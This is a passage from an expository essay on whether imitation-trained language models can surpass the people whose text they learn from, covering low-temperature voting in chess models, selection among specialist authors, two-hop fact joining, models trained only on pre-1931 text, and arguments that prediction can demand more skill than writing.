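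These figures are shares of pages, not words, and they include pages that a person wrote and a chatbot only revised. The share was 11.6% in the most central group of websites, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% in the least connected group, which includes small businesses and personal sites. Visokay and colleagues also cite a study by the marketing firm Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English articles levelled off in 2025. The overall share can still rise as long as new pages contain more AI text than old ones.

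A given corpus can contain much less AI text than the current web does. Counting back from Visokay and colleagues' figures suggests that about 11% of pages had some AI text at the start of 2025, when Olmo 3's web data ends. Many of the crawls in that data were made years before ChatGPT was released. Olmo 3's developers also saved generated exercises for a short stage after the main stage of training.

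How machine-written text affects the cap depends on which machine wrote it. A machine translation passes on what the original author knew, except where it mistranslates. But GPT-5.6 was trained with reinforcement learning, and some of the solutions it writes may be better than any human example it saw. A new model trained to predict those solutions is still learning by imitation, but the best solutions it learns from may be a machine's.

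## Averaging away the mistakes of many people

The proof that an exact copy can't beat its best source assumes that the copy answers with its learned probabilities unchanged. Anyone running a model can break that assumption by lowering the temperature. Zhang and colleagues explain the effect with a chess game in a full auditorium. Ben, who has never played before, faces Shannon, a decent player. The people in the audience know the game but play it badly, and at every turn each of them shouts out a move for Ben. If his queen is under attack, most of them will notice. Each of them would blunder once or twice in a game of their own, but at different moments, so if Ben always plays the move he hears most, he avoids nearly all of these blunders and plays better than anyone in the audience.

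A model trained on the audience's games can do the same thing. The probability it gives a move is the share of the audience who would play it. At temperature 1, it in effect picks one person at random each turn and copies their move, blunders included. Close to temperature 0, it plays the most popular move, even if less than half of the audience would play it.

### Two crowds with the same accuracy

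Suppose a question has one right answer and 50 wrong ones. If many people each answer correctly 20% of the time and their errors spread evenly, each wrong answer gets 1.6% of the responses. The right answer is then 12.5 times as common as any wrong one, even though most responses are wrong.

At temperature 1, a model that imitates this crowd scores 20%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities, which gives 0.04 for the right answer and 0.000256 for each wrong answer, or 0.0128 for all the wrong answers together. The model then scores 0.04/0.0528, or 76%.

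In a second crowd, people are also right 20% of the time, but 30% of their answers are one particular misconception. The other 50% spread evenly over the remaining 49 wrong answers. The copies score as follows:

| Temperature | Scattered errors | One shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 99.8% | 16% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 2% |
| near 0 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

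The second copy improves a little at first, because a moderate temperature takes probability away from the scattered errors. At lower temperatures, the misconception displaces every other answer, and the vote is wrong every time. Individuals are equally accurate in both crowds, so their accuracy isn't enough to predict whether a vote will help. That depends on whether any single wrong answer is more popular than the right one.

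### When the vote beats the best person

Write $\hat f_T$ for the copy at temperature $T$, and $\hat f_{\max}$ for a model that always gives the most probable answer, choosing evenly between ties. Proposition 2 of Zhang and colleagues is that

$$R(\hat f_{\max}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

if and only if there is some temperature $\tau$ between 0 and 1 such that

$$R(\hat f_T) > \max_i R(f_i) \quad \text{for every } T \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } \tau.$$

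In words, the copy beats the best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures exactly when the vote does. As $T$ falls to 0, the probabilities of $\hat f_T$ approach those of $\hat f_{\max}$, so its score does too. If the vote's score is above the best expert's, the copy's score must also be above it once $T$ is low enough. The other direction is immediate, because $T=0$ is the vote itself. (Zhang and colleagues define temperature with a slightly different formula from the usual one, but the limit at 0 is the same.)

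On an exam with one point per right answer, and leaving ties aside, the vote's score is the share of questions on which the most common answer is right. Take the three people who scored 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, whose exact copy could only get 0.7. If the exam is true-or-false and their errors are independent, at least two of them are right on 78.8% of the questions. The vote therefore scores 0.788, which is above their average but just below the best of the three. Now suppose each question has many possible answers and no two people ever give the same wrong answer. The vote is still right on the same 78.8% of questions. On another 18.8%, only one person is right and all three disagree, so picking one of their answers at random is right a third of the time. This raises the copy's score to 0.85, which is higher than the score of anyone it learned from.

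Proposition 3 shows that even one person can be enough. Let $f^*$ be a perfect answerer, and let $f_\rho$ be an expert who answers perfectly except that, with probability $\rho$, they pick at random from the set $\mathcal{Y}$ of possible answers:

$$f_\rho(y|x) = \frac{\rho}{|\mathcal{Y}|} + (1-\rho)\, f^*(y|x).$$

For any $\rho$ strictly between 0 and 1, a model trained only on this expert outperforms the expert at every sufficiently low temperature. The random picks add the same probability to every answer, so the right answer remains the most likely however large $\rho$ is, and the result follows from Proposition 2. The crowd with scattered errors is an example, since its answers have the same distribution as those of an expert who has 51 possible answers and guesses at random 81.6% of the time.

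Averaging removes an expert's errors only if they are slips that vary randomly. Someone who firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will write "Sydney" every time, and a model trained only on that person's writing will do the same at any temperature.

### Three chess models

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on three ChessFormer models, each with 50 million parameters. The training games came from the website Lichess, where people played about a billion games between January and October 2023. ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500 each learned only from players rated no higher than the number in the model's name. An average player is rated around 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score roughly 95% of the points in games between them.

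The models learned to play chess by predicting the next character in written game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". They were not given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

To rate the models, the researchers used Stockfish, a strong chess program with adjustable levels. They first had three of its levels play several hundred games on Lichess against bots built to play like people of known ratings. The three levels earned ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level. If it couldn't produce a legal move in five tries, it lost the game. They tested the models at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5.

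At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, far above anyone they had learned from. They surpassed their players only at low temperatures, as the propositions predict. ChessFormer 1500 roughly matched its players. Zhang and colleagues got the idea for the study from an earlier model, Maia 1, which learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and plays at about 1500.

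A ChessFormer chooses one character at a time, so its vote differs slightly from the one in the auditorium. Suppose 30% of players would push a pawn with "e4", 20% would play the knight move "Nf3" and 15% the knight move "Nc3". The most popular move is "e4", but the most popular first character is "N", with 35%, so the model starts with "N" and plays "Nf3". Chatbots have the same quirk because they write one token at a time.

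The ratings also partly measure how well a model keeps track of a board it isn't shown. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) trained a similar 50-million-parameter model further on grandmasters' games and had it always choose the most probable character. The resulting models lost roughly 13% to 22% of their games by making an illegal move. When only legal moves were allowed, the scores of the five best models rose by 11 to 15 points out of 100. A ChessFormer at temperature 0.001 gains little from its five tries at a legal move, because it writes practically the same thing each time, so the low-temperature ratings are, if anything, too low.

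### Where the gain came from

Lowering the temperature could improve play by making every move slightly better or by preventing a few disastrous ones. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at temperature 0.001 against the weakest of the three Stockfish levels. For each of its moves, about 38 a game, they drew 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1. Stockfish then estimated the chance of winning after each one.

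On average, the low-temperature move left the model with a 40.0% chance of winning, compared with 37.8% for the alternatives. It was Stockfish's first choice 30% of the time instead of 23%, and among Stockfish's top five 67% of the time instead of 56%. Zhang and colleagues found that the average gain came mainly from large improvements in a small number of positions, some of them worth more than five percentage points. This fits the auditorium story, where Ben gains most when a minority of the audience would lose his queen.

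### Why the third model stalled

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Players rated 1500 make fewer slips that could be averaged away, and they fall short of 2000-rated players mostly because they lack knowledge that other 1500-rated players lack too.

To check this, the researchers measured how much the players in each dataset disagreed. In a position $x$ with $n_x$ legal moves, where a share $p(y|x)$ of the players chose move $y$, the measure is

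$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{\log_2 n_x} \sum_y p(y|x) \log_2 p(y|x).$$

The measure of disagreement is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally popular. The researchers sampled a million games from each dataset and kept the positions that came up more than 100 times, which left around 3,000 positions per dataset. Average disagreement was highest among players rated up to 1000 and lowest among those rated up to 1500.

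This supports their explanation only weakly. There are only three datasets. Most positions between about move 16 and the endgame occur just once, so the measure leaves out much of the part of the game where players have to think for themselves. It also counts harmless disagreements, such as a preference for one good opening over another, the same as blunders.

All three models finished at around 1500, and the games they trained on seem to have limited them more than the size of the network did. In a later test, Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, had ChessFormer 1500 and a model of equal size by Adam Karvonen, who had not capped the players' ratings, each play 1,000 games against Stockfish. ChessFormer 1500 scored 1733 and Karvonen's model 1873. (These ratings are on Stockfish's own scale, so they don't mean that ChessFormer 1500 outplayed its players.) When Frisoni and colleagues trained all four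 models further on grandmasters' games, the results improved only slightly as the cap rose from 1000 to 1500, and then jumped for Karvonen's model. However, Karvonen's model also differed in other ways, such as how many games it learned from.

A real copy can also be worse than its sources. In Karvonen (2024), *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, the players' average rating was 1690, which Karvonen describes as higher than the model's own ability. Proposition 2 does not apply to this model because it assumes a perfect copy, and the model often loses track of the pieces.

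### A hundred simulated experts

Chess players' errors are hard to control, but Abreu and colleagues simulated experts whose errors they could control. They used a network of about 25,000 entities and 54,500 fictional facts. For each expert and each fact, they decided at random whether the expert would know it. If not, they replaced the correct answer with something of the same type, such as another country for a country, and the expert kept that false belief. To test a trained GPT-2 model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is", and checked how it finished. At temperature 1, GPT-2 only matched the experts.

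With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right when it always chose the most probable token. On a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. Having many experts was crucial because each one keeps repeating its own false beliefs. Low temperature can't correct a single such expert, and with only a handful, the right answer may not be the most common.

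Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a small mathematical model. Five experts sorted points into ten classes, each using a slightly wrong version of the correct rule. A model trained to copy them beat the best expert when their versions differed a lot and the temperature was low. Zhang and colleagues also tested language models with up to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages, and lower temperatures improved those answers too. But nobody measured how well the people who wrote the training text would have done, so this result only shows that the vote removes noise.

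### Errors that people share

The simulated experts erred independently because Abreu and colleagues programmed them to. Real people read the same textbooks and make the same plausible mistakes, and Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions about a subject. In 1980, nearly every doctor would have blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. A model that gave the most common answer in the medical literature of the time would have given the same answer with great confidence, and none of that literature would have blamed the bacterium that causes most ulcers.

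Even a modest overlap in errors makes a crowd much less useful. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. They calculate that the ten are worth only about 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for averaging $n$ estimates whose errors have correlation $c$ gives the same figure:

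$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)c} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5.$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/c$, or about 4.8, so a million judges with the same overlap would be worth fewer than five independent ones. Nobody has a comparable figure for the people who wrote a training corpus, and it surely varies by subject. But the formula shows why the number of writers alone is a poor guide to how much averaging reduces error.

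Machine-written text probably makes the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer and when they are individually more accurate. If a growing part of the web comes from a few good chatbots, a new model trained on it gets much more text but few new independent sources.

### What a vote can't find

A vote can only choose among answers that somebody gave. Zhang and colleagues state that their results are not evidence that a model could find solutions that human experts could not. The results show a model making fewer mistakes, which in chess was enough to turn it from a weak player into an average one.

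Making fewer mistakes can still make a big difference in long pieces of work. Suppose a calculation has 50 steps and each person gets each step right 90% of the time, with scattered errors. Only about one person in 200 would get through it without a mistake, while a model that takes the most popular option at every step would almost always succeed. The model might even finish a calculation that nobody had ever completed, although most people already knew how to do each step.

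Voting makes things worse when progress depends on a step that most people miss. If one player in twenty sees a winning sacrifice and the rest prefer a safe move, a model that copies them plays the sacrifice 5% of the time at temperature 1 and never near temperature 0. Frisoni and colleagues think chess models trained on everybody's games tend to suppress rare but effective strategies in this way. Voting can also lose knowledge that only specialists have. If three maritime lawyers and a hundred other people have answered a question about salvage rights, and most of the hundred share the same wrong idea, a simple vote produces the wrong answer.

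## Selecting and combining what different specialists know

Giving each person one vote fails when people who share a mistake outnumber the specialists who know better. In a real corpus, though, three maritime lawyers would write textbooks and articles about salvage rights, while most of a hundred other people would never mention the subject. The proof for exact copies assumed that every expert answers every kind of question equally often. Without that assumption, a copy can beat its best source even at temperature 1 with no voting.

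Take a corpus with two authors. A lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones, and a doctor is right on 90% of medical questions and 30% of legal ones. On an exam with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. Each also wrote 90% of the text in their own field and 10% of the text in the other. Asked a legal question, an exact copy gives the lawyer's answer 90% of the time and the doctor's answer 10% of the time, so its chance of being right is

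$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.84.$$

The calculation is the same for medical questions, so the copy scores 84% on the whole exam. If the two people had each written half the text in both fields, the copy would have scored 60%, the same as each of them. If each had written 90% of the text in the other person's field, it would have scored 36%.

More fields make the difference larger. Suppose there are 100 specialists, each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other 99. On an exam that covers every field equally, each of them scores 30.6%. If each specialist again writes 90% of the text in their own field, the copy still scores 84%.

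### The exact condition

Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection, and their Theorem 2.1 gives a condition for it with two experts, $a$ and $b$. As before, $r_x(f_a)$ is expert $a$'s average reward on question $x$, and $w_a(x)$ is the share of the answers to $x$ that $a$ wrote. If the copy beats both experts, then

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\big(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b)\big)\big(w_a(x)-w_b(x)\big)\Big] > 0.$$

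So each expert must, on the whole, write more on the questions they answer better than the other does. On every question, the lawyer and the doctor differ by 0.6 in accuracy and by 0.8 in share, and the more accurate one has the larger share, so $S = 0.48$.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. The proof starts from two inequalities, one for beating each expert, and adds them together, which loses information. To get the exact condition, note that the two shares add up to 1, so $w_a = \tfrac12\big(1 + (w_a - w_b)\big)$ and $w_b = \tfrac12\big(1 - (w_a - w_b)\big)$. Putting these into the copy's score gives

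$$R(\hat f) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[w_a(x)\, r_x(f_a) + w_b(x)\, r_x(f_b)\big] = \frac{R(f_a)+R(f_b)}{2} + \frac{S}{2}.$$

The better expert's score is the same average plus half the gap between the two, $\tfrac12|R(f_a)-R(f_b)|$. The copy therefore beats both experts exactly when

$$S > |R(f_a)-R(f_b)|.$$

Suppose the lawyer also knows a lot of medicine and is right on 90% of legal and 80% of medical questions, while the doctor is right on 85% of medical and 20% of legal ones. Each still writes 90% of the text in their own field, where they are also the more accurate of the two. $S$ is 0.30, so Theorem 2.1's condition holds. But the lawyer averages 85% and the doctor 52.5%, a gap of 0.325, and the copy scores 83.75%, slightly less than the lawyer. If each wrote only about their own field, the copy would score 87.5%, more than the lawyer.

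Few people are like this lawyer, and nobody would do well on an exam that covered every subject in a corpus. People's overall scores would differ much less than their scores in each subject, so even fairly weak specialization should be enough.

Selection alone can't make the copy more accurate than the better expert on any single question, so its accuracy in the first example is at most 90%. Sampling at a low temperature can raise this to nearly 100%, but only if the specialists' mistakes are random slips rather than firm beliefs.

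### Who writes about what

Nobody has measured how closely $w_i(x)$ follows expertise in a real corpus, and it must vary a lot between subjects. Few people other than specialists write about liver transplants, but many non-specialists write about diet.

The wording of a question also matters, because $x$ includes all the text that comes before the answer. If a question about salvage looks like part of a law journal, lawyers wrote most of the text that resembles it. A model might also learn which kinds of source are reliable. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) mentions two earlier studies in which language models absorbed more from sources that the rest of their training data confirmed than from sources it contradicted. Developers also change the shares by giving extra weight to sources such as mathematics pages. All of this makes a model more likely to give specialists' answers, although a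 single prompt may not elicit everything it has pooled from different authors.

### Experts who know 1% of the facts

Abreu and colleagues tested selection on the network of fictional facts they had used for voting. They divided it into 5,000 clusters of connected facts, which stood for fields of knowledge, and gave each simulated expert a level of accuracy in every cluster. Overall, each expert knew either 1% or 10% of the facts. A setting $\alpha$ controlled how closely the experts kept to their own fields. An expert who was right about a share $s$ of the facts in a cluster wrote down a fact that came up from it with probability $\alpha s + (1-\alpha)$. Experts never wrote about clusters they knew nothing about when $\alpha = 1$, but they wrote down a fifth of the facts that came up from those clusters when $\alpha = 0.8$, the lowest value tested.

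The researchers trained GPT-2 on a million paragraphs by these experts. Its accuracy rose with $\alpha$, and with enough experts it was nearly perfect, even when each knew only 1% of the facts.

Having many experts matters because at least one of them has to know each fact. If each expert knew a random 1% of the facts, 100 experts would leave 37% of them unknown to anyone, while 500 would leave less than 1%.

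A rough calculation shows how much of the result is due to selection. Suppose each expert knows 1% of the clusters perfectly and has everything else wrong. For every expert who knows a given fact, 99 don't, and at $\alpha = 0.8$ those 99 together write almost 20 false versions for every true one. A model that copied this mix exactly would be right about 5% of the time, which is five times as often as any of the experts. The rest of the improvement has to come from voting, and Abreu and colleagues seem to have used the model's most probable answer here as well.

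They present selection as a way to succeed when non-experts share misconceptions, but the false beliefs in this experiment were again random substitutions, different for each expert. If the 99 had all believed the same false thing, it would have won the vote by 20 to 1. In this simplified version, the truth would win only with $\alpha$ above about 0.99, which means that people hardly ever write about subjects they know nothing about. The experiment shows that a model can assemble a nearly complete body of knowledge from experts who each have a tiny part of it, but it doesn't test how well selection works when many people share the same mistake.

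### Joining facts from two experts

By 1986, some medical papers had reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others had reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder that cuts off circulation to the fingers, have unusually viscous blood. Nobody seemed to have connected the two findings. That year the information scientist Don Swanson did, and suggested treating Raynaud's with fish oil. A small clinical trial later found that it helped some patients.

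A large corpus must contain many such pairs of facts. Nobody has answered the questions that need both facts, so those questions don't resemble anything in the training data. Another premise of the proof for exact copies therefore fails. No weighted average of the experts' answers would help either, because no expert has the answer.

To test whether a model can join such pairs, Abreu and colleagues gave each simulated expert a single cluster and, for simplicity, made everything the experts wrote true. They then asked what they call two-hop questions, such as "What is the award received by the screenwriter of Glyndor Aetheralis?" One expert knows who the screenwriter is, and another knows which award that person received. They trained Llama 3.2, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta, on six million paragraphs of single facts. To show it what a two-hop answer looks like, they added up to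 80,000 two-hop sentences in which one expert knew both facts.

The model learned the single facts almost perfectly, but joining facts from different experts was much harder:

| Method | Correct answers to two-hop questions across experts |
|---|---|
| Shortcut: name the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Training with all 80,000 two-hop sentences | 34% |
| The same, with the single facts phrased in more varied ways | 37% |
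| Writing down the name in the middle before answering | over 60% |

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of different two-hop sentences in the data. It rose a little more when the single facts appeared in several wordings, from plain templates to flowery encyclopedia entries, but rewording the two-hop sentences made no difference.

Abreu and colleagues offer an explanation for why the number of two-hop sentences matters. A model could memorize each of these sentences separately, which takes one entry per sentence, or it could store each single fact once and learn to chain facts together, which takes one entry per fact plus a fixed overhead. Chaining is therefore simpler once the sentences outnumber the facts by enough. If training favours simple solutions, the model should then learn to chain, which also works for facts from different experts. However, the network had about 54,500 facts,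 and the model still got two thirds of the questions wrong after seeing 80,000 two-hop sentences. Either the overhead is large or training doesn't reliably find the simpler solution.

The last row of the table is the most encouraging. When the model first writes the screenwriter's name, "Ithryndor Glaciaris", it splits a question that nobody could answer into two simpler questions, each of which somebody could answer. Selection is then enough for each. Much of the difficulty came from doing both steps without writing anything down. Current chatbots usually write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, although developers get them to do this well with training that goes beyond imitation.

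### Facts that no document states

The clues to a fact can also be spread across many documents, none of which states it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes five tasks of this sort. In one, the researchers trained a language model further on sentences that gave the distances between well-known cities and a city identified only by a code number. When asked, the model could identify the city as Paris without writing out any reasoning. In some cases, the model succeeded after this kind of training but failed when given similar examples in a prompt. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

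*Out-of-Context Abduction* is about inferring an explanation from observations. After learning descriptions of several invented chatbots, GPT-4o could name one of them from samples of that chatbot's replies. The paper also lists a 2025 finding that models can describe a behaviour developers trained into them, even though no training example described it.

So a model trained only to predict text can end up with true beliefs that no author wrote down. But the conditions were easy, because the researchers trained the models on little besides the clues. In an ordinary corpus, the clues to an unknown fact would be a tiny fraction of the text, and most of them wouldn't identify the same object by the same code. The researchers also knew the answers in advance, so it was easy to ask the right questions.

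### Asking for someone wiser than anyone

Everything so far uses knowledge that the people who wrote the training data had between them, or that follows from what they wrote. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", in which a model would acquire an ability that is not in the data in any form, and leave it to future work.

In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, whether next-token prediction could ever surpass human performance. Sutskever said it could, because a user could ask a good enough model what "a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do, even if no such person exists. To predict ordinary people well, he argued, a model has to work out how their thoughts, feelings and ideas lead to what they do, and it can use this to guess how someone with different characteristics would behave.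 He expected this to work to a considerable degree, though not indefinitely.

How convincing this is depends on how the imagined person differs from real people. If that person combines a surgeon's knowledge of anatomy with a statistician's knowledge of clinical trials, the model has data on both, though from separate texts. But the corpus contains no text by anyone wiser than all of its authors, so training never corrected the model's guesses about what such a person would say. Dearnaley's doubts about extrapolating from the smartest authors are based on the same lack of data. A model asked to write as such a person could produce text that merely sounds wise, which is common in the corpus.

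Still, a model can extrapolate successfully when it has learned a method. If it has learned how to add by studying examples with numbers of up to ten digits, it may add twelve-digit numbers correctly without having seen any. Sutskever's argument holds only if something similar is true of insight.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) denies that it is. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes deduction, which applies known rules, from induction, which finds rules in many examples, and abduction, which invents an explanation. His case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Einstein had too little data to find the theory by induction, and he couldn't have deduced its starting assumptions, because he deduced everything else from them. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly derive the theory's consequences from Einstein's assumptions, but is "structurally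 incapable" of coming up with the assumptions. He suggests that a model would need something closer to physical experience, such as a simulation of the world built from images and other senses.

This argument rests on one historical case, and its premises don't rule out that a model could do abduction by recombining ideas. Much human invention looks like recombination from the outside. Zhang Jiaxin's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* based on reporting in *Nature*, describes how in May 2026 an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, called this a real conceptual advance that introduced some small new abstractions, but noted that the system was still combining ideas from the existing literature. The result suggests that combining existing ideas can produce real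 advances, though, like other recent AI mathematics, it doesn't settle what imitation alone can do.

### Models that have read only old text

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people had written by 1911 to test whether it would discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

This test doesn't work on modern models because their training data contains the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how much difference that makes. It gave an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's and Lorentz's accounts of why fast-moving objects behave as they do, and asked which of the two reinterpreted the existing theory. With the real names in place, the model chose correctly 87% of the time. When every name and symbol was disguised, it was right 48%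 of the time, which is about chance. The only exception was relativity, where it stayed at 100% because the formula $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ is recognizable whatever symbols it uses. Telling a modern model to ignore what it learned about later events isn't reliable either, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. The largest of these that its developers know of is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, less than a twentieth of Olmo 3's main corpus. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a smaller model, TypewriterLM, on text from 1700 to 1913. They compared it with talkie, with GPT-1900 (which the independent researcher Michael Hla trained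 on text from before 1900) and with a small modern model:

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier school science questions | Harder school science questions | Events before the cutoff recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% | 6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% | 6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% | not tested |

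The science questions are multiple choice, and guessing would get about 25% of them right. To count as recalling an event, a model had to give the correct year and some correct detail. The recall figures are for versions of the models with further training to follow instructions. A model that barely beats guessing on school science is unlikely to discover general relativity, although the modern wording of such tests does put models trained on old text at a disadvantage. On a different test, of common sense, GPT-1900 improved from 32% to 36% when Luo and colleagues rewrote the questions in the style of the 1800s.

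Hla tried anyway. According to Zhang Jiaxin, he gave his model descriptions of physical effects already observable at the time, and the thought experiment about a person in a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. On the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, and often produced text that sounded like the physics of the period but got the relationships between the effects wrong.

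In an easier test, Levine and colleagues showed their old-text models a few short programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked them to write new ones. The models occasionally succeeded, larger ones slightly more often. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the function that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The examples in the prompt supplied most of what the model needed to write this program, although nobody in 1930 could have written it.

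We can learn little from these failures about the limits of imitation, because the models are so weak. The problem is partly the quality of the text. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raises this to 70%. The subject matter is also a problem. Library books make up over 97% of TypewriterLM's corpus, while the collection of Royal Society papers makes up 0.13%. Einstein's early papers were in German, but both talkie and TypewriterLM learned mainly or entirely from English.

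A success would also be hard to interpret, because text from after a model's cutoff can get into its training data. Talkie learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and picked up some facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany, probably from misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a long-running series that the library catalogue dated by its first volume. The models recalled less than 1% of the events after their cutoffs, but most of them also recall very few events from before the cutoff, so their training data may contain more about later events than this figure suggests. If one of them did produce general relativity, researchers would first need to check whether a later physics textbook had got into its training data.

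A cutoff of 1911 also makes Hassabis's test easier than it sounds. By then Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, the kind of leap Zahavy thinks a language model can't make. A model trained on a good collection of German physics journals would have seen both. It would still have to work out curved spacetime, which took Einstein four more years.

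Better versions of the test are possible. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, which they thought would be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes avoiding leaks altogether by giving an AI system an artificial world with hidden laws and seeing whether it finds them. If AI systems succeeded at such tasks but still made no comparable discoveries about the real world, the reason might be that the remaining laws of physics are too complex or too hard to test.

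Mullainathan and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind, which Zhang Jiaxin also describes. They trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. Sutskever assumes that predicting data well enough requires understanding what produced it, and one short formula had produced all of this data. The model learned something about the orbits, but when the researchers looked for the law it was using, they found a different incorrect law for each planetary system.

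## Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Another objection to the human-level cap is that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, makes this argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and guessing the next word of every text on the internet. He thinks this task can require more intelligence than any of the people who wrote those texts had.

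### Factors and hashes

Suppose a web page lists pairs of prime numbers, each pair preceded by its product, as in "8051, 83, 97". Whoever made the list picked 83 and 97 and multiplied them. A model predicting the text from left to right has to work out 83 from 8051, which means factoring. Factoring is much harder than multiplying when the numbers are long. A computer can multiply two 125-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, while the team that factored a 250-digit number in 2020 used about 2,700 years of processor time.

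We can work out how much factoring would lower the loss. Take two random 100-digit primes. A digit that could be anything costs $\ln 10$, or 2.3, so each prime costs about 230 and their 200-digit product about 460. (This ignores small savings, such as knowing that a long prime never ends in 5.)

| Order in the text | Loss if the model can multiply and divide | Loss if it can also factor |
|---|---|---|
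| Prime, prime, product | 230 + 230 + 0 = 460 | 230 + 230 + 0 = 460 |
| Product, prime, prime | 460 + 230 + 0 = 690 | 460 + 0 + 0 = 460 |

In the standard theory of information, which assumes unlimited computing power, the order of the data makes no difference, as the right-hand column shows. Finzi and colleagues point out that the order does matter to a predictor with limited computing power. Much of cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

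Yudkowsky's other example is a hash, a short code that a fixed procedure computes from a piece of text. One common procedure turns "hello" into 5d41402abc4b2a76b9719d911017c592. Computing the code from the word is easy, but the practical way to recover the word from the code is to try one word after another until the code matches. Anyone with a computer could write a web page that lists hashes, each followed by its original word, but predicting the word after an unfamiliar hash would require recovering it from the code.

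The writer has an advantage because they can choose the answer and work backwards to the question. Ordinary writing has milder versions of this. A crossword setter starts with a word and invents a clue for it, and a teacher who wants an equation with a neat solution starts from the solution. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) likewise argues that predicting the next words is "sometimes much harder" than writing them.

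Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT models to factor large numbers. The examples only show that predicting a text may take more ability than its writer has.

### What only the writer knows

It takes no particular skill to make up words on the spot, such as "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Yudkowsky imagines a mind that hears the first three words, has perhaps read everything the speaker ever posted online, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. Such a mind could imitate the speaker convincingly, but it would be far more capable than the speaker, because it would have to infer the habits and passing thoughts that led the speaker to say "mongo".

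Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects in the comments that a mind like this belongs among "weird and incomprehensible Gods". A mind with limited resources would hardly spend them on predicting random words. It's unclear how much of the loss on "mongo" any predictor could remove, since much of what went on in the speaker's head probably left no trace in anything they wrote.

Human text also contains mistakes for a model to predict. For example, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column will write that 52 − 38 is 26. Yudkowsky compares a model that predicts such mistakes to an actress playing an error-prone character. An actress who correctly guesses which errors the character would make is less error-prone than the character. Kulveit replies that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to run the same faulty process, and that predicting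 random errors is like predicting lottery numbers.

Kulveit is right about this child, because a model could write "26" without being able to subtract. But the corpus also contains answers from children who use other faulty methods and from people who subtract correctly. A model that predicts all these answers has to be able to apply every method and infer from a person's earlier answers which one they are using, which none of the children has to do.

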